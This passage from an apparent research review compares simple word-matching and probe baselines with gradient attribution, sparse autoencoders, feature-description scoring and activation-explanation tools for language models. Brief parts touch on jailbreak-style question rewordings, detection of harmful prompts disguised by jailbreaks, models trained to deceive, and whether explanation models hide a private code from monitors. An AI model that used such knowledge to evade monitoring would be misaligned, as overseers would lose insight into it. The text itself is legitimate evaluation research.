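For facts, the subtraction puts BM25 at a disadvantage. Subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" cancels "Paris" and leaves only "France" minus "Germany". A sentence about French cheese can then score as well as one that places Paris in France. Something similar probably happened with the other two patterns. The contrast between "few cars" and "all cars" raises the score of any sentence containing "few", even if it doesn't contain "there are".

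Gradient scores don't cancel like this, because a token's gradient also depends on the words around it. But an auditor normally has only the model's answer, with no incorrect version to subtract. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences using the correct sentence alone, BM25 did substantially better on facts. K-FAC did about the same on facts but much worse on reflexives and on words like "anymore". Word matching therefore does better on facts in the realistic version of the test than the table suggests.

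K-FAC's successes also often shared words with the query. Of the reflexive sentences it found, 96% had the same pronoun as the query, so a query with "himself" rarely turned up a sentence with "herself" or "themselves". For words like "anymore", 79% of the sentences it found had the same word as the query.

Many of the sentences that K-FAC ranked highly did not contain the pattern. Sindlinger and colleagues judged most of these indirectly relevant. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" might help the model link a pronoun to an earlier noun. For facts learned from Wikipedia, only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, and 66% mentioned just one. In 22% of cases, the sentence was a fragment without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute the high ranking of these fragments to scaling every gradient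 to length one, which makes a single name in a very short text count for more.

Nobody retrained the models without just the single-name sentences, so we don't know whether these partial matches helped the model. Some may have helped, while others merely contained a matching name. Chang and colleagues also found partial matches among TrackStar's results.

### Invented encyclopedia articles with misleading copies

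Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tried to weaken word matching more directly. They had three language models write short encyclopedia articles about people, places and ideas that don't exist. After removing near-duplicates and topics that might be real, they had 3,537 articles, which they call FakeWiki. They then added three kinds of variants:

- Paraphrases state the same facts in different words.
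- Retro-generated documents hide the facts in an article on an unrelated topic, for example in a footnote or a figure caption, worded so that a keyword search shouldn't find them.
- Anti-documents keep the topic's name and as much of the original wording as possible, but change or delete the facts needed to answer the test questions.

An anti-document is a lexical distractor that copies the supporting document, whereas a CATT distractor copies the query. The anti-document is about as long as the supporting document, so length alone can't mislead a method.

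The researchers trained nine open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on all of these texts and asked five short questions about each article. They also reworded the questions in four ways that resemble attempts to get around a model's safety training: replacing words with unrelated ones, adding a role-play scenario, surrounding the question with filler, and asking it indirectly. A method succeeds if its top ten documents include the original article, its paraphrase or the document with the hidden facts. The table shows success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent.

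| Method | Plain question | Replaced words | Role-play | Filler | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinHash, question and answer | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| SBERT embeddings, answer only | 3.7 | 35.7 | 10.6 | 12.9 | 3.5 |
| SBERT embeddings, question and answer | 28.9 | 9.5 | 19.9 | 18.5 | 4.0 |
| BGE embeddings, question and answer | 33.3 | 13.4 | 30.6 | 13.8 | 5.9 |
| SteerFuse | 57.8 | 37.7 | 43.5 | 38.1 | 9.6 |
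| ScoringModel | 76.7 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 63.5 | 18.2 |

MinHash, the only lexical method in the comparison, scored near zero, but it is a poor choice for this task. It works well for finding near-duplicates, and the researchers used it for that when they built FakeWiki. It estimates what share of the short word sequences in two texts appear in both. The questions have at most 20 words and the answers at most five, so even if both consisted entirely of phrases from a 500-word article, the overlap would be only about 25/500, or 5%. BM25 avoids this problem because it adjusts only partly for a document's length. The researchers didn't run BM25, so the near-zero scores don't show how it would do. They also didn't test any gradient method.

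The wording of the question greatly affects how well the embedding baselines work. Including the question in the search raised SBERT's success rate from 3.7% to 28.9% when the questions were plain, but lowered it from 35.7% to 9.5% when they contained unrelated words. An auditor could easily try the search both with and without the question.

SteerFuse combines the SBERT ranking with a score from the model under study. To compute this score, it averages the model's final-layer activations as the model reads a document, then compares the average with the vectors the model uses to produce its answer's tokens. On average, the combination scored only 2 points above the better of its two parts, and Li and colleagues credit SBERT with about 96% of the gain from combining them. The activations helped most when the question contained replaced words, adding about 7.5 points. These figures seem inconsistent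 with the table, where SteerFuse does twice as well as SBERT on plain questions. One possible explanation is that SteerFuse used a stronger form of SBERT search than the baseline did.

ScoringModel, the best method, is a small neural network trained to place an answer near its supporting documents and away from anti-documents. Li and colleagues trained it on answers about 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest. Averaged over all models and kinds of question, it scored 52.2%, compared with 37.3% for the best baseline.

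Looking inside the model explains only part of ScoringModel's advantage. ScoringModel can use the model's activations, SBERT embeddings or both. For plain questions, embeddings alone worked best, so most of the gain there came from training on labelled examples. With the smallest model, TinyLlama, even the untrained SBERT search scored 77.1%, against 78.2% for ScoringModel. Activations clearly helped with replaced words, where ScoringModel scored more than three times as high with activations alone as with embeddings alone.

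In practice, auditors rarely have thousands of answers whose sources are already known, so they might not be able to train such a network. The top-ten measure also hardly penalizes confusing an article with its anti-document, because a method that ranks both near the top still succeeds. Checking only the first result is stricter. For plain questions to Llama-3.1-8B, ScoringModel ranked a supporting document first 56.2% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the best embedding baseline.

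### When shared words are enough

Word matching finds supporting documents when the query and the evidence share a word that few other documents contain. CATT's function names are such words, and 2,500 distractors lowered BM25's score only from 1.00 to 0.89. Once the subtraction has removed "Paris", word matching has to rely on names like "France", which appear in too many unrelated sentences to identify the evidence. *DATE-LM*'s swapped answers create the same problem with "Canada". In FTRACE-SYNTH, the query and its evidence can use different names for the same thing, so they may not share a rare word.

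The conditions also explain why the gradient methods' failures in CATT don't imply that their scores contain no evidence. After the repair, the same gradients were enough to find nearly every document about a function. The averaging and the loss had hidden this evidence. For routing rules, even the repaired scores performed far worse than a simple list of shared property words.

None of the three studies tested BM25 after removing the rare word. CATT changed the phrasing around the function's name but kept the name in both the query and the documents, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that future benchmarks should remove this shortcut. Sindlinger and colleagues removed one of the two names in a fact from the ranking formula, but the sentences still contained both. FakeWiki's hidden-fact documents come closest, because the prompt used to write them asked for answers that a keyword search would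 miss. A fair test would have BM25 search for only those documents, leaving out the original articles and paraphrases. This would take very little compute, since there are only a few thousand short texts to search.

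## Sparse autoencoders against probes, prompts and random features

The comparisons so far were about finding the training documents behind an output. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to study a model's activations. Most of the simpler alternatives to SAEs prompt a model or fit something basic to its activations, so they are not lexical. Very few studies have also tried counting words.

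### Training an SAE and using its features

The encoder of an SAE computes the features f, and the decoder rebuilds the activation x from them as x̂ = D f + c. Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one feature. In the basic version, training minimizes

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fⱼ

The sum is the total activity of the features, and λ sets how much it counts. Suppose activations had only two numbers and D held the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, but it is also 5 times the third. Both versions are exact, with a total activity of 7 and 5, so training favors the single feature. Nothing in the loss requires such a direction to stand for a concept. (The activity penalty also shrinks the features that remain active, so newer designs penalize the number of active features or keep only the k largest.)

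Real SAEs are much bigger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on the 2,304-dimensional activations of one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, whereas fitting a linear probe to a thousand labelled examples takes seconds.

To classify texts with an SAE, a researcher picks the few features whose average activity differs most between the two classes and fits a logistic regression to them. To steer a model, the researcher sets feature j to a chosen value α while the model writes. This changes the reconstruction by (α − fⱼ) dⱼ, where dⱼ is the feature's direction. Adding back the part of x that the SAE failed to rebuild gives a new activation of

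x + (α − fⱼ) dⱼ

A simpler variant adds a multiple of dⱼ. Both variants also work with directions that don't come from an SAE. Difference-in-means, for example, takes the average activation over texts that contain a concept, subtracts the average over texts that don't, and uses the result as the direction.

### Word counts tie with the best single feature

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses on two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts for each of four layers. The concepts came from descriptions that a language model had written for SAE features. For each concept, the training data had 72 texts that contain it, written by GPT-4o-mini, and 72 that don't, taken from Gemma's ordinary answers. The test texts also included hard negatives, which use a related word in another sense. For a concept about river banks, a hard negative might be a text about savings banks.

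In the table, detection is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
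| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |

The lexical baseline, bag of words, splits each text at spaces, counts the words and fits a logistic regression to the counts. It uses nothing from Gemma, yet it ties with the best SAE feature selected using the labelled examples. Using Gemma's activations does help, since difference-in-means, which uses them, puts 5.8% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 8.6% for bag of words.

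Some of this success may have little to do with the concepts, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training texts and Gemma wrote the negative ones. A classifier can therefore score well partly by telling the two models' text apart. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that bag of words exploits statistical biases in generated text. The hard negatives, which GPT-4o-mini also wrote, limit this advantage but probably don't remove it.

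The 0.695 in the table comes from the feature whose description supplied the concept. The same SAE usually contained another feature that matched the description much better, so Wu and colleagues blame the low score at least partly on the descriptions, which tend to be about particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

### Probing under difficult conditions

An SAE can add little to a probe that has plenty of clean training data, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs in harder conditions in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. A classifier built on a few meaningful features should be more reliable in those conditions than one built on thousands of raw activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, on questions such as whether a headline ran on the front page, and trained probes on Gemma 2 9B. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class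 as rare as 5%, flipped up to half of the labels, or tested on texts unlike the training texts.

To avoid picking out the SAE's wins with hindsight, they simulated a researcher choosing among methods. For each dataset, the researcher tries five standard methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and records its test score. The researcher then repeats this with SAE probes added. Under normal conditions, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The average did not improve with scarce or unbalanced data either. For flipped labels and unfamiliar texts, where validation data can mislead, they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

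One test on unfamiliar texts shows that a feature can come close to word matching. A feature with a fitting description scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English text, but its score dropped to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. The feature did not activate on the French phrase at all, and it activated less on every other translation they tried than on the English.

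Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE features as classifiers, which Kantamneni and colleagues suspect was due to a weak baseline. Anthropic had taken each feature's highest value over all the tokens of a text, and had done the same with each number in the raw activations. That is reasonable for features, but a single number in a raw activation has no particular meaning, so its highest value is of little use. A better baseline learns one vector, q, that decides how much each token counts, and another, v, that reads off the property:

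score = Σₜ wₜ (xₜ · v), where the weights wₜ = softmax(xₜ · q) are positive and add up to 1

On a random sample of datasets, SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. Taking the highest value over all tokens raised that to 19.6%, but the baselines were still using only the last token. When the baselines could use the whole text too, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. These percentages fit only 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper gives the sample as 60. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the paper, the team called its results "substantially more negative" than those it had posted a few months before.

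### Google DeepMind's test and its decision

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar outcome on a safety task, detecting harmful user requests. They trained on about 4,000 prompts. Some were disguised with jailbreaks (wording that tries to get around a model's safety training), and others contained harmful text in a harmless request, such as a request to count the words in that text. They tested on different datasets with new jailbreaks and new harmless requests.

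A linear probe scored above 0.999 out of 1 even on the new data. No single SAE feature could fit the training data, but a probe on about 20 features could. That probe also did well on held-out prompts of the same kind, but it was clearly worse than the linear probe on the new data. Further training the SAEs on chat conversations closed about half of the gap. The SAE reconstructions also lost some of the relevant information, since a linear probe trained on them scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new data than one trained on the original activations.

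The team did not run a bag-of-words baseline, which would have been a useful comparison. Word counts should do poorly on this test because a harmful request and an instruction to put the same request in capitals share nearly all their words.

After these results and similar ones from other groups, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority and turned to other topics, including comparing related models and studying models trained to deceive. Smith and colleagues doubted that SAEs would transform the field and suspected that it had invested too much in them, though they did not call SAEs useless. They also became less sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a probe on unfamiliar data. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, and an SAE may represent a misleading pattern just as neatly as the real one.

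### Steering

Prompting steers Gemma far better than the other methods in AxBench. Another language model writes the prompt, which tells Gemma to work the concept into its answers. This baseline is hard to beat because Gemma's developers trained it to follow instructions, but it is also what anyone who wanted that behavior would try first. More surprisingly, the probe steers worse than the SAE, even though it detects concepts about as well as any method. A direction that separates texts well therefore does not necessarily make the model write about the concept.

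Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs because of the feature descriptions it used. They instead named features with tags from eleven Stack Exchange forums, so a feature active mostly in posts tagged "baseball" got that name. They kept the 50 best-matching feature-tag pairs and used them to steer Gemma 2 9B. For several forums the SAE did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, roughly 0.6 for this model, but prompting still did better.

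This is good evidence that some features steer well, but weaker evidence about how the methods rank, because the LoRA score comes from different concepts. Prompting also improved with the new names, perhaps because they were simpler, and LoRA might have too. Keeping only the best matches in effect let the SAE's features determine the concepts, whereas a developer normally starts with a concept in mind. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength separately for each feature and present this as a change from AxBench, though Wu and colleagues describe doing the same.

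*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports a direct comparison in which the simpler method did better. On CLaS-Bench, which tests whether steering can make a model answer in a chosen language, difference-in-means scored 84.5 on raw activations and 42.3 on SAE features. The two used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

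### SAEs with random parts

Probes and prompts test whether an SAE is the best tool for a task. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual scores depend on the SAE having learned anything much. They made three handicapped versions:

- In the frozen decoder, every feature's direction is random and stays fixed. Only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
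- In the frozen encoder, the random part is what makes a feature active. The SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

The table shows results for one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B. Explained variance measures reconstruction quality, and 1 is perfect. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best feature or the best five. Guessing gives about 0.5. The editing test copies feature values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

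| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The best single feature in an SAE with random directions gets 87% of the trained SAE's margin over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, because some of its tens of thousands of features will line up with a given concept by chance. On a test of how well written descriptions predict when features are active, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90.

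No single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on every score, so the paper's claim that the baselines "match" them is too strong. Among the baselines, the frozen decoder does best on probing and the soft-frozen decoder does best on editing. Across all models and layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on reconstruction.

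The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random, because its limit leaves plenty of room for learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions are a stricter test, and they do worse.

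A 2025 study by Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomized the language model instead of the SAE, training SAEs on transformers with random weights. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the average interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models in several settings. One likely reason is that even a random transformer gives each word its own vector. An SAE can then find a feature that is active only on "Warsaw", which looks perfectly interpretable but only matches a word. Smith and colleagues make a related point with an imaginary SAE that would get an excellent average interpretability score because most of its features each detect one particular pair of words, even though a few uninterpretable features do everything else.

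### How reliable the SAE benchmarks are

If random parts lower scores so little, the benchmarks may be at fault. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE benchmarks. It repeated each test on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked scores as SAEs trained, and checked several of the tests on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features.

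Two of the six metrics failed badly. Both delete features tied to a concept and measure the effect on probes. Spurious Correlation Removal tests whether the deletion removes the bias from a deliberately biased probe, and Targeted Probe Perturbation tests whether it harms the probe for that concept more than the others. With 500 features deleted, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made the SAEs worse. On the artificial data, Targeted Probe Perturbation at its usual setting had no correlation (−0.03) with how well an SAE had found the true features. Spurious Correlation Removal ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

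Probing held up better, and its most reliable version was based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, while the standard version uses only five. Chanin calculates that two single runs of the standard version's one-feature test must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. The trained SAE and the frozen decoder in the table above differ by 0.029, so a single run of each would not be enough to distinguish them. With 113 datasets the threshold drops to 0.004, so running the frozen versions on that test would show much more clearly how much an SAE gains from training.

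Even the better tests were poor at distinguishing SAEs that differed only slightly, which are the ones developers usually want to compare. Chanin trained four variants of one design, three times each. Only 7 of 34 measures clearly separated the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the measures that did not, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

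### Finding what nobody has labelled

Most of these tests begin with a known concept and labelled examples, the situation probes are designed for. But an auditor may not know what to look for. An SAE provides tens of thousands of candidate features without labels, and some may be active where nobody expected. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept this argument. They advise starting with a well-tuned probe when the property is known, and with directions in the raw activations when the goal is steering. They find an SAE more compelling when a reusable set of features helps with discovery or with comparisons across many questions.

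The best evidence comes from using SAEs to study texts. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) runs each document through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and uses an SAE with 65,536 features to record each feature's highest value in the document. To compare two collections, it counts how many documents in each have a given feature and subtracts one count from the other. The documents can come from any model, because only the reader needs an SAE.

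They used this SAE method to compare the answers of different chatbots to the same prompts. They found, for example, that Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in questions more often than nine other models. For comparison, they also had a language model read pairs of answers, list the differences and summarize them. A language model then checked the differences proposed by both methods against all the answers. The differences found with the SAE were larger on average, and the language-model method used two to eight times as many tokens. The SAE method's count includes the tokens for rewriting feature descriptions, but not the training of the SAE, which the company Goodfire had already done.

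This comparison should have included a lexical baseline. Each text is already labeled by the collection it comes from, so anyone can train a bag-of-words classifier to tell the two collections apart and read off the words with the largest weights. This would probably have revealed some of the SAE's discoveries, such as that a fine-tuned model inserted stray words like "nobody" and "everybody" into its answers, and that math prompts in a certain format led a model to write "I hope it is correct". It would be less likely to reveal the habit of pointing out ambiguities, which has no fixed vocabulary.

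Looking for unexpected correlations within one collection is a fairer test of discovery, because there is no label to train on. Jiang and colleagues mixed ten generated texts with planted correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, into 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the correlations, while a language model that read the whole collection found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. On real comments and web text, the correlated pairs the SAE found also held up better than those from the language model or from a correlated topic model, a lexical method based on which words tend to occur in the same documents.

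Researchers have also used SAEs to find dataset flaws they weren't looking for. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed the flaw, which presumably helped their linear probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end in a period and the human ones in a space. They also found many wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset. They could reproduce both findings with logistic regression, the first by running the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most. But the SAE had already shown them what to look for, and confirming a flaw is easier than noticing it. On the mislabelled sentences, a single SAE feature was also considerably more accurate than logistic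 regression.

An auditor's main worry is what an SAE leaves out. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, ranging from common to very rare. The best of four SAE designs recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all from the most common. A hidden behavior that appears only in unusual circumstances would be among the rare features. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that two SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds share only about 30% of their features, so what an SAE leaves out also depends partly on chance.

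Someone without labelled examples must also rely on the written descriptions of features, and AxBench's SAE scored 0.695 instead of 0.917 under that condition. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out places in Italy almost perfectly, but its description read "names of researchers and scientific authors". Jiang and colleagues had descriptions for only 61,521 of their SAE's 65,536 features, and they suggest that this is because Goodfire had removed many of the harmful ones.

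## Written explanations of features and activations: do they say more than the text does?

An SAE has too many features for people to describe by hand, so language models write the descriptions and usually grade them too. Newer tools skip the features and have a language model describe a whole activation in prose. The descriptions read well, but they may contain only what someone could have worked out by reading the original text.

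### How language models explain and score features

The usual pipeline has three steps:

1. Run the model and its SAE over a large collection of text, and keep passages on which the feature is active.
2. Show some of these passages to a language model, the explainer, and ask for a short description of what activates the feature.
3. Give the description and some new passages to another language model, the scorer, and see how well it predicts where the feature is active.

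The last step has several versions. In simulation, the scorer predicts the feature's activity on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In detection, the scorer decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, the scorer decides whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description. A common score for detection and fuzzing is balanced accuracy, which averages the scorer's accuracy on active passages and its accuracy on inactive ones, so guessing gives 0.5.

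The choice of passages can decide the result. Suppose a feature is active on four passages about savings banks, all containing the word "bank", and inactive on four passages about football and cooking. The descriptions "the word bank" and "financial institutions" both sort all eight correctly and score 1.00, because no inactive passage contains the word or mentions finance.

Now add two sentences, "We had a picnic on the river bank" and "The credit union raised its lending rates". The scores then depend on what the feature really responds to:

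| What activates the feature | River bank | Credit union | Score of "the word bank" | Score of "financial institutions" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bank" in any sense | active | inactive | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Financial institutions under any name | inactive | active | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| "Bank" only in the financial sense | inactive | inactive | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Both descriptions in the last row are wrong, but they still tie at 0.92. Randomly chosen passages rarely include sentences like these two, so a feature that only matches a word can easily get a description that sounds like a concept.

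### Good scores without the description

Some test sets have a more basic flaw. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that simple rules could beat the scorers without using the description. Much of the data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores SAE features with their descriptions and scores. In its fuzzing runs for GPT-2 small, each active passage is a 17-token window cut around the feature's strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token in 91.3% of cases. The ninth token is almost always marked in active passages and almost never marked in inactive ones.

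The table compares the rules with language-model scorers on the same items. The scores are balanced accuracy, except in the last row, which gives a correlation.

| Test data | Rule that ignores the description | Rule | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, 500 GPT-2 small features | "Yes" if the middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Same | Count the marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, 12 Gemma 2 features | Count the marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
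| OpenAI's simulation data, 400 GPT-2 XL neurons | Predict activity on the first five passages | 0.227 | 0.160 |

Counting the marks works because the pipeline put more of them on inactive passages than on active ones. For GPT-2 small, the averages were 3.6 and 1.9. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most active passages first. In current versions of delphi, a widely used open-source pipeline from EleutherAI, every inactive passage has a mark at the same position, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978.

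The middle-token result is less certain because it depends on an assumption about the marks. Neuronpedia doesn't store them, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version of the code had produced them. If the marks on inactive passages had fallen at random, the middle-token rule would have scored 0.880, which is not significantly higher than the language models' scores. The counting rule doesn't depend on this assumption.

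The language models also show little sign of having used the shortcuts. They rarely followed the middle-token rule in the few GPT-2 items where it gives the wrong answer, and GPT-4's input did not include the order of OpenAI's passages. The rules make a score of 0.84 poor evidence for a description, but they don't show that the scorer ignored the description.

Chen removed the position shortcut by cutting 64-token windows with the peak at a random place, after which the best fixed-position rule scored only 0.015. For fuzzing, giving inactive passages the same distribution of marks as active ones would keep any rule that uses only the marks from scoring above 0.5. Chen proved this but did not build such a test set. To deal with the ordering of passages, Chen split the simulation score into one part for predicting which passages are active and another for predicting which tokens are active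 within them.

Descriptions still helped on the new windows. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the right descriptions and 0.013 when they were shuffled. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Jev's average had been higher on Neuronpedia's windows, at 0.478, but its scores put the 49 features in a similar order on both sets (a rank correlation of 0.73). The shortcuts may therefore have raised the scores without changing which features scored highest.

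These results show that the descriptions contain information about the features, but not whether that information goes beyond a list of words, because Chen's rules used neither the text nor the description. An obvious lexical baseline would list the tokens on which a feature peaked in one set of passages and look for them in another.

Removing the shortcuts would still leave a lot of noise in the scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) rescored the same features after changing one part of the pipeline at a time. The table shows the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, for SAEs on the small model Pythia-160M. A value near 1 means the scores hardly change, and estimates can fall slightly below zero.

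| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of active passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

The random draw of texts accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on this model, and the design of the SAE accounted for less than 7%. The design's largest share in any of the tests was 11%, for detection scores on the larger model Apertus-8B, where the draw accounted for 50%. For both simulation and detection, the ten best features under one draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as expected by chance.

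This is a serious problem for anyone picking individual features to study. It matters less for comparing two SAEs by their average scores, because averaging over about 250 features reduces independent noise by a factor of about 16. But averaging doesn't remove the effect of using different texts. The average simulation score on Pythia ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the text collection, so scores from two papers that used different collections aren't comparable.

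### From an activation to prose

An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study that researchers fine-tune to answer questions about activations. They insert an activation at a placeholder token in one of the oracle's early layers and ask, for example, "Is the model uncertain about something?" *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports that the original recipe used about a million training examples. In around 600,000 of them, the question was which words came before or after the token that produced the activation. Most of the others were about the instructions the model had received, and 60,000 were more general questions and answers.

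This training makes an oracle good at recovering nearby text. If the text mentions modular arithmetic and the oracle's output describes the model as uncertain about it, the oracle may only have recovered the words "modular arithmetic". Researchers call this text inversion.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the version that Anthropic uses to test its Claude models. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer V receives an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor R receives only z and tries to rebuild h. Training minimizes

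|h − R(z)|², where z = V(h)

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. The reported score is the share of variance explained, so 0.7 means the squared error is 30% of what always guessing the average activation would give.

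Training from scratch produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. Opus was given only the text and prompted to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point, so the introspective tone of NLA explanations comes partly from a model that had no access to the activations. Training on these summaries alone brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4, about half of the 0.6 to 0.8 reached after reinforcement learning.

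The two copies might develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. But the explanations also make many false statements about the text, and the rate of false statements hardly changed with training. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at neighboring tokens are more often true.

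A good reconstruction is weak evidence for any particular claim in an explanation. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) ran competing explanations through the reconstructor of one natural language autoencoder (NLA) and compared the results with the real activation. The right explanation produced a closer reconstruction than explanations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the competitor was a copy of the right explanation with one claim made false, the original won only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Denamganaï attributes this to training, which compares a reconstruction with a single target and never requires a description to rule anything out.

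The method also takes a lot of compute. Training the NLA for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 GPUs after the summary stage. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### What an activation can add to the text

A model computes its activations from the text and its weights. Anyone with both could recompute them, so the only information an activation can add to the text is about the model, such as what it has learned or what it will do next. Denamganaï similarly argues that a monitoring tool that reads activations can beat a reader of the transcript only on claims that the transcript doesn't settle.

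One way to test whether an explanation says more than the text is to ask questions about the model's knowledge or behavior and compare the tool's answers with those of a control that sees only the text. The control should see the whole text, not just the tokens near the activation. It should also be at least as capable as the model inside the tool and have the same training in answering questions, since a weak control would make the tool look better than it is. The other way is to keep the text the same, change the model, and check whether the explanation changes to match.

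### Readers that see only the text

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) applies this control to two forerunners of activation oracles. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a copy of the model with no further training, and LIT fine-tunes the copy to answer questions about activations. The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The table shows average accuracy.

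| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Same model, text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

They also trained a model to rebuild the input text from Llama's activations. Llama then answered from the rebuilt text alone and again averaged 0.64. LIT's score is not evidence that it used the activations in some other way, though it may have.

Li and colleagues designed a test that required information about the model under study by fine-tuning that model on invented people whom the verbalizer had never encountered. When people's attributes fitted their names, LIT named the right country for 72% of them, compared with 36% for the text-only control. LIT seems to have guessed from the names, because its accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the attributes, and both methods scored zero on every question when the names and attributes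 were both invented.

A general tool may have scored zero partly because the activations contained little information about the answers. Even a linear probe trained for the task got only 18% to 38% right on a larger set of invented people, with at most ten possible answers per question.

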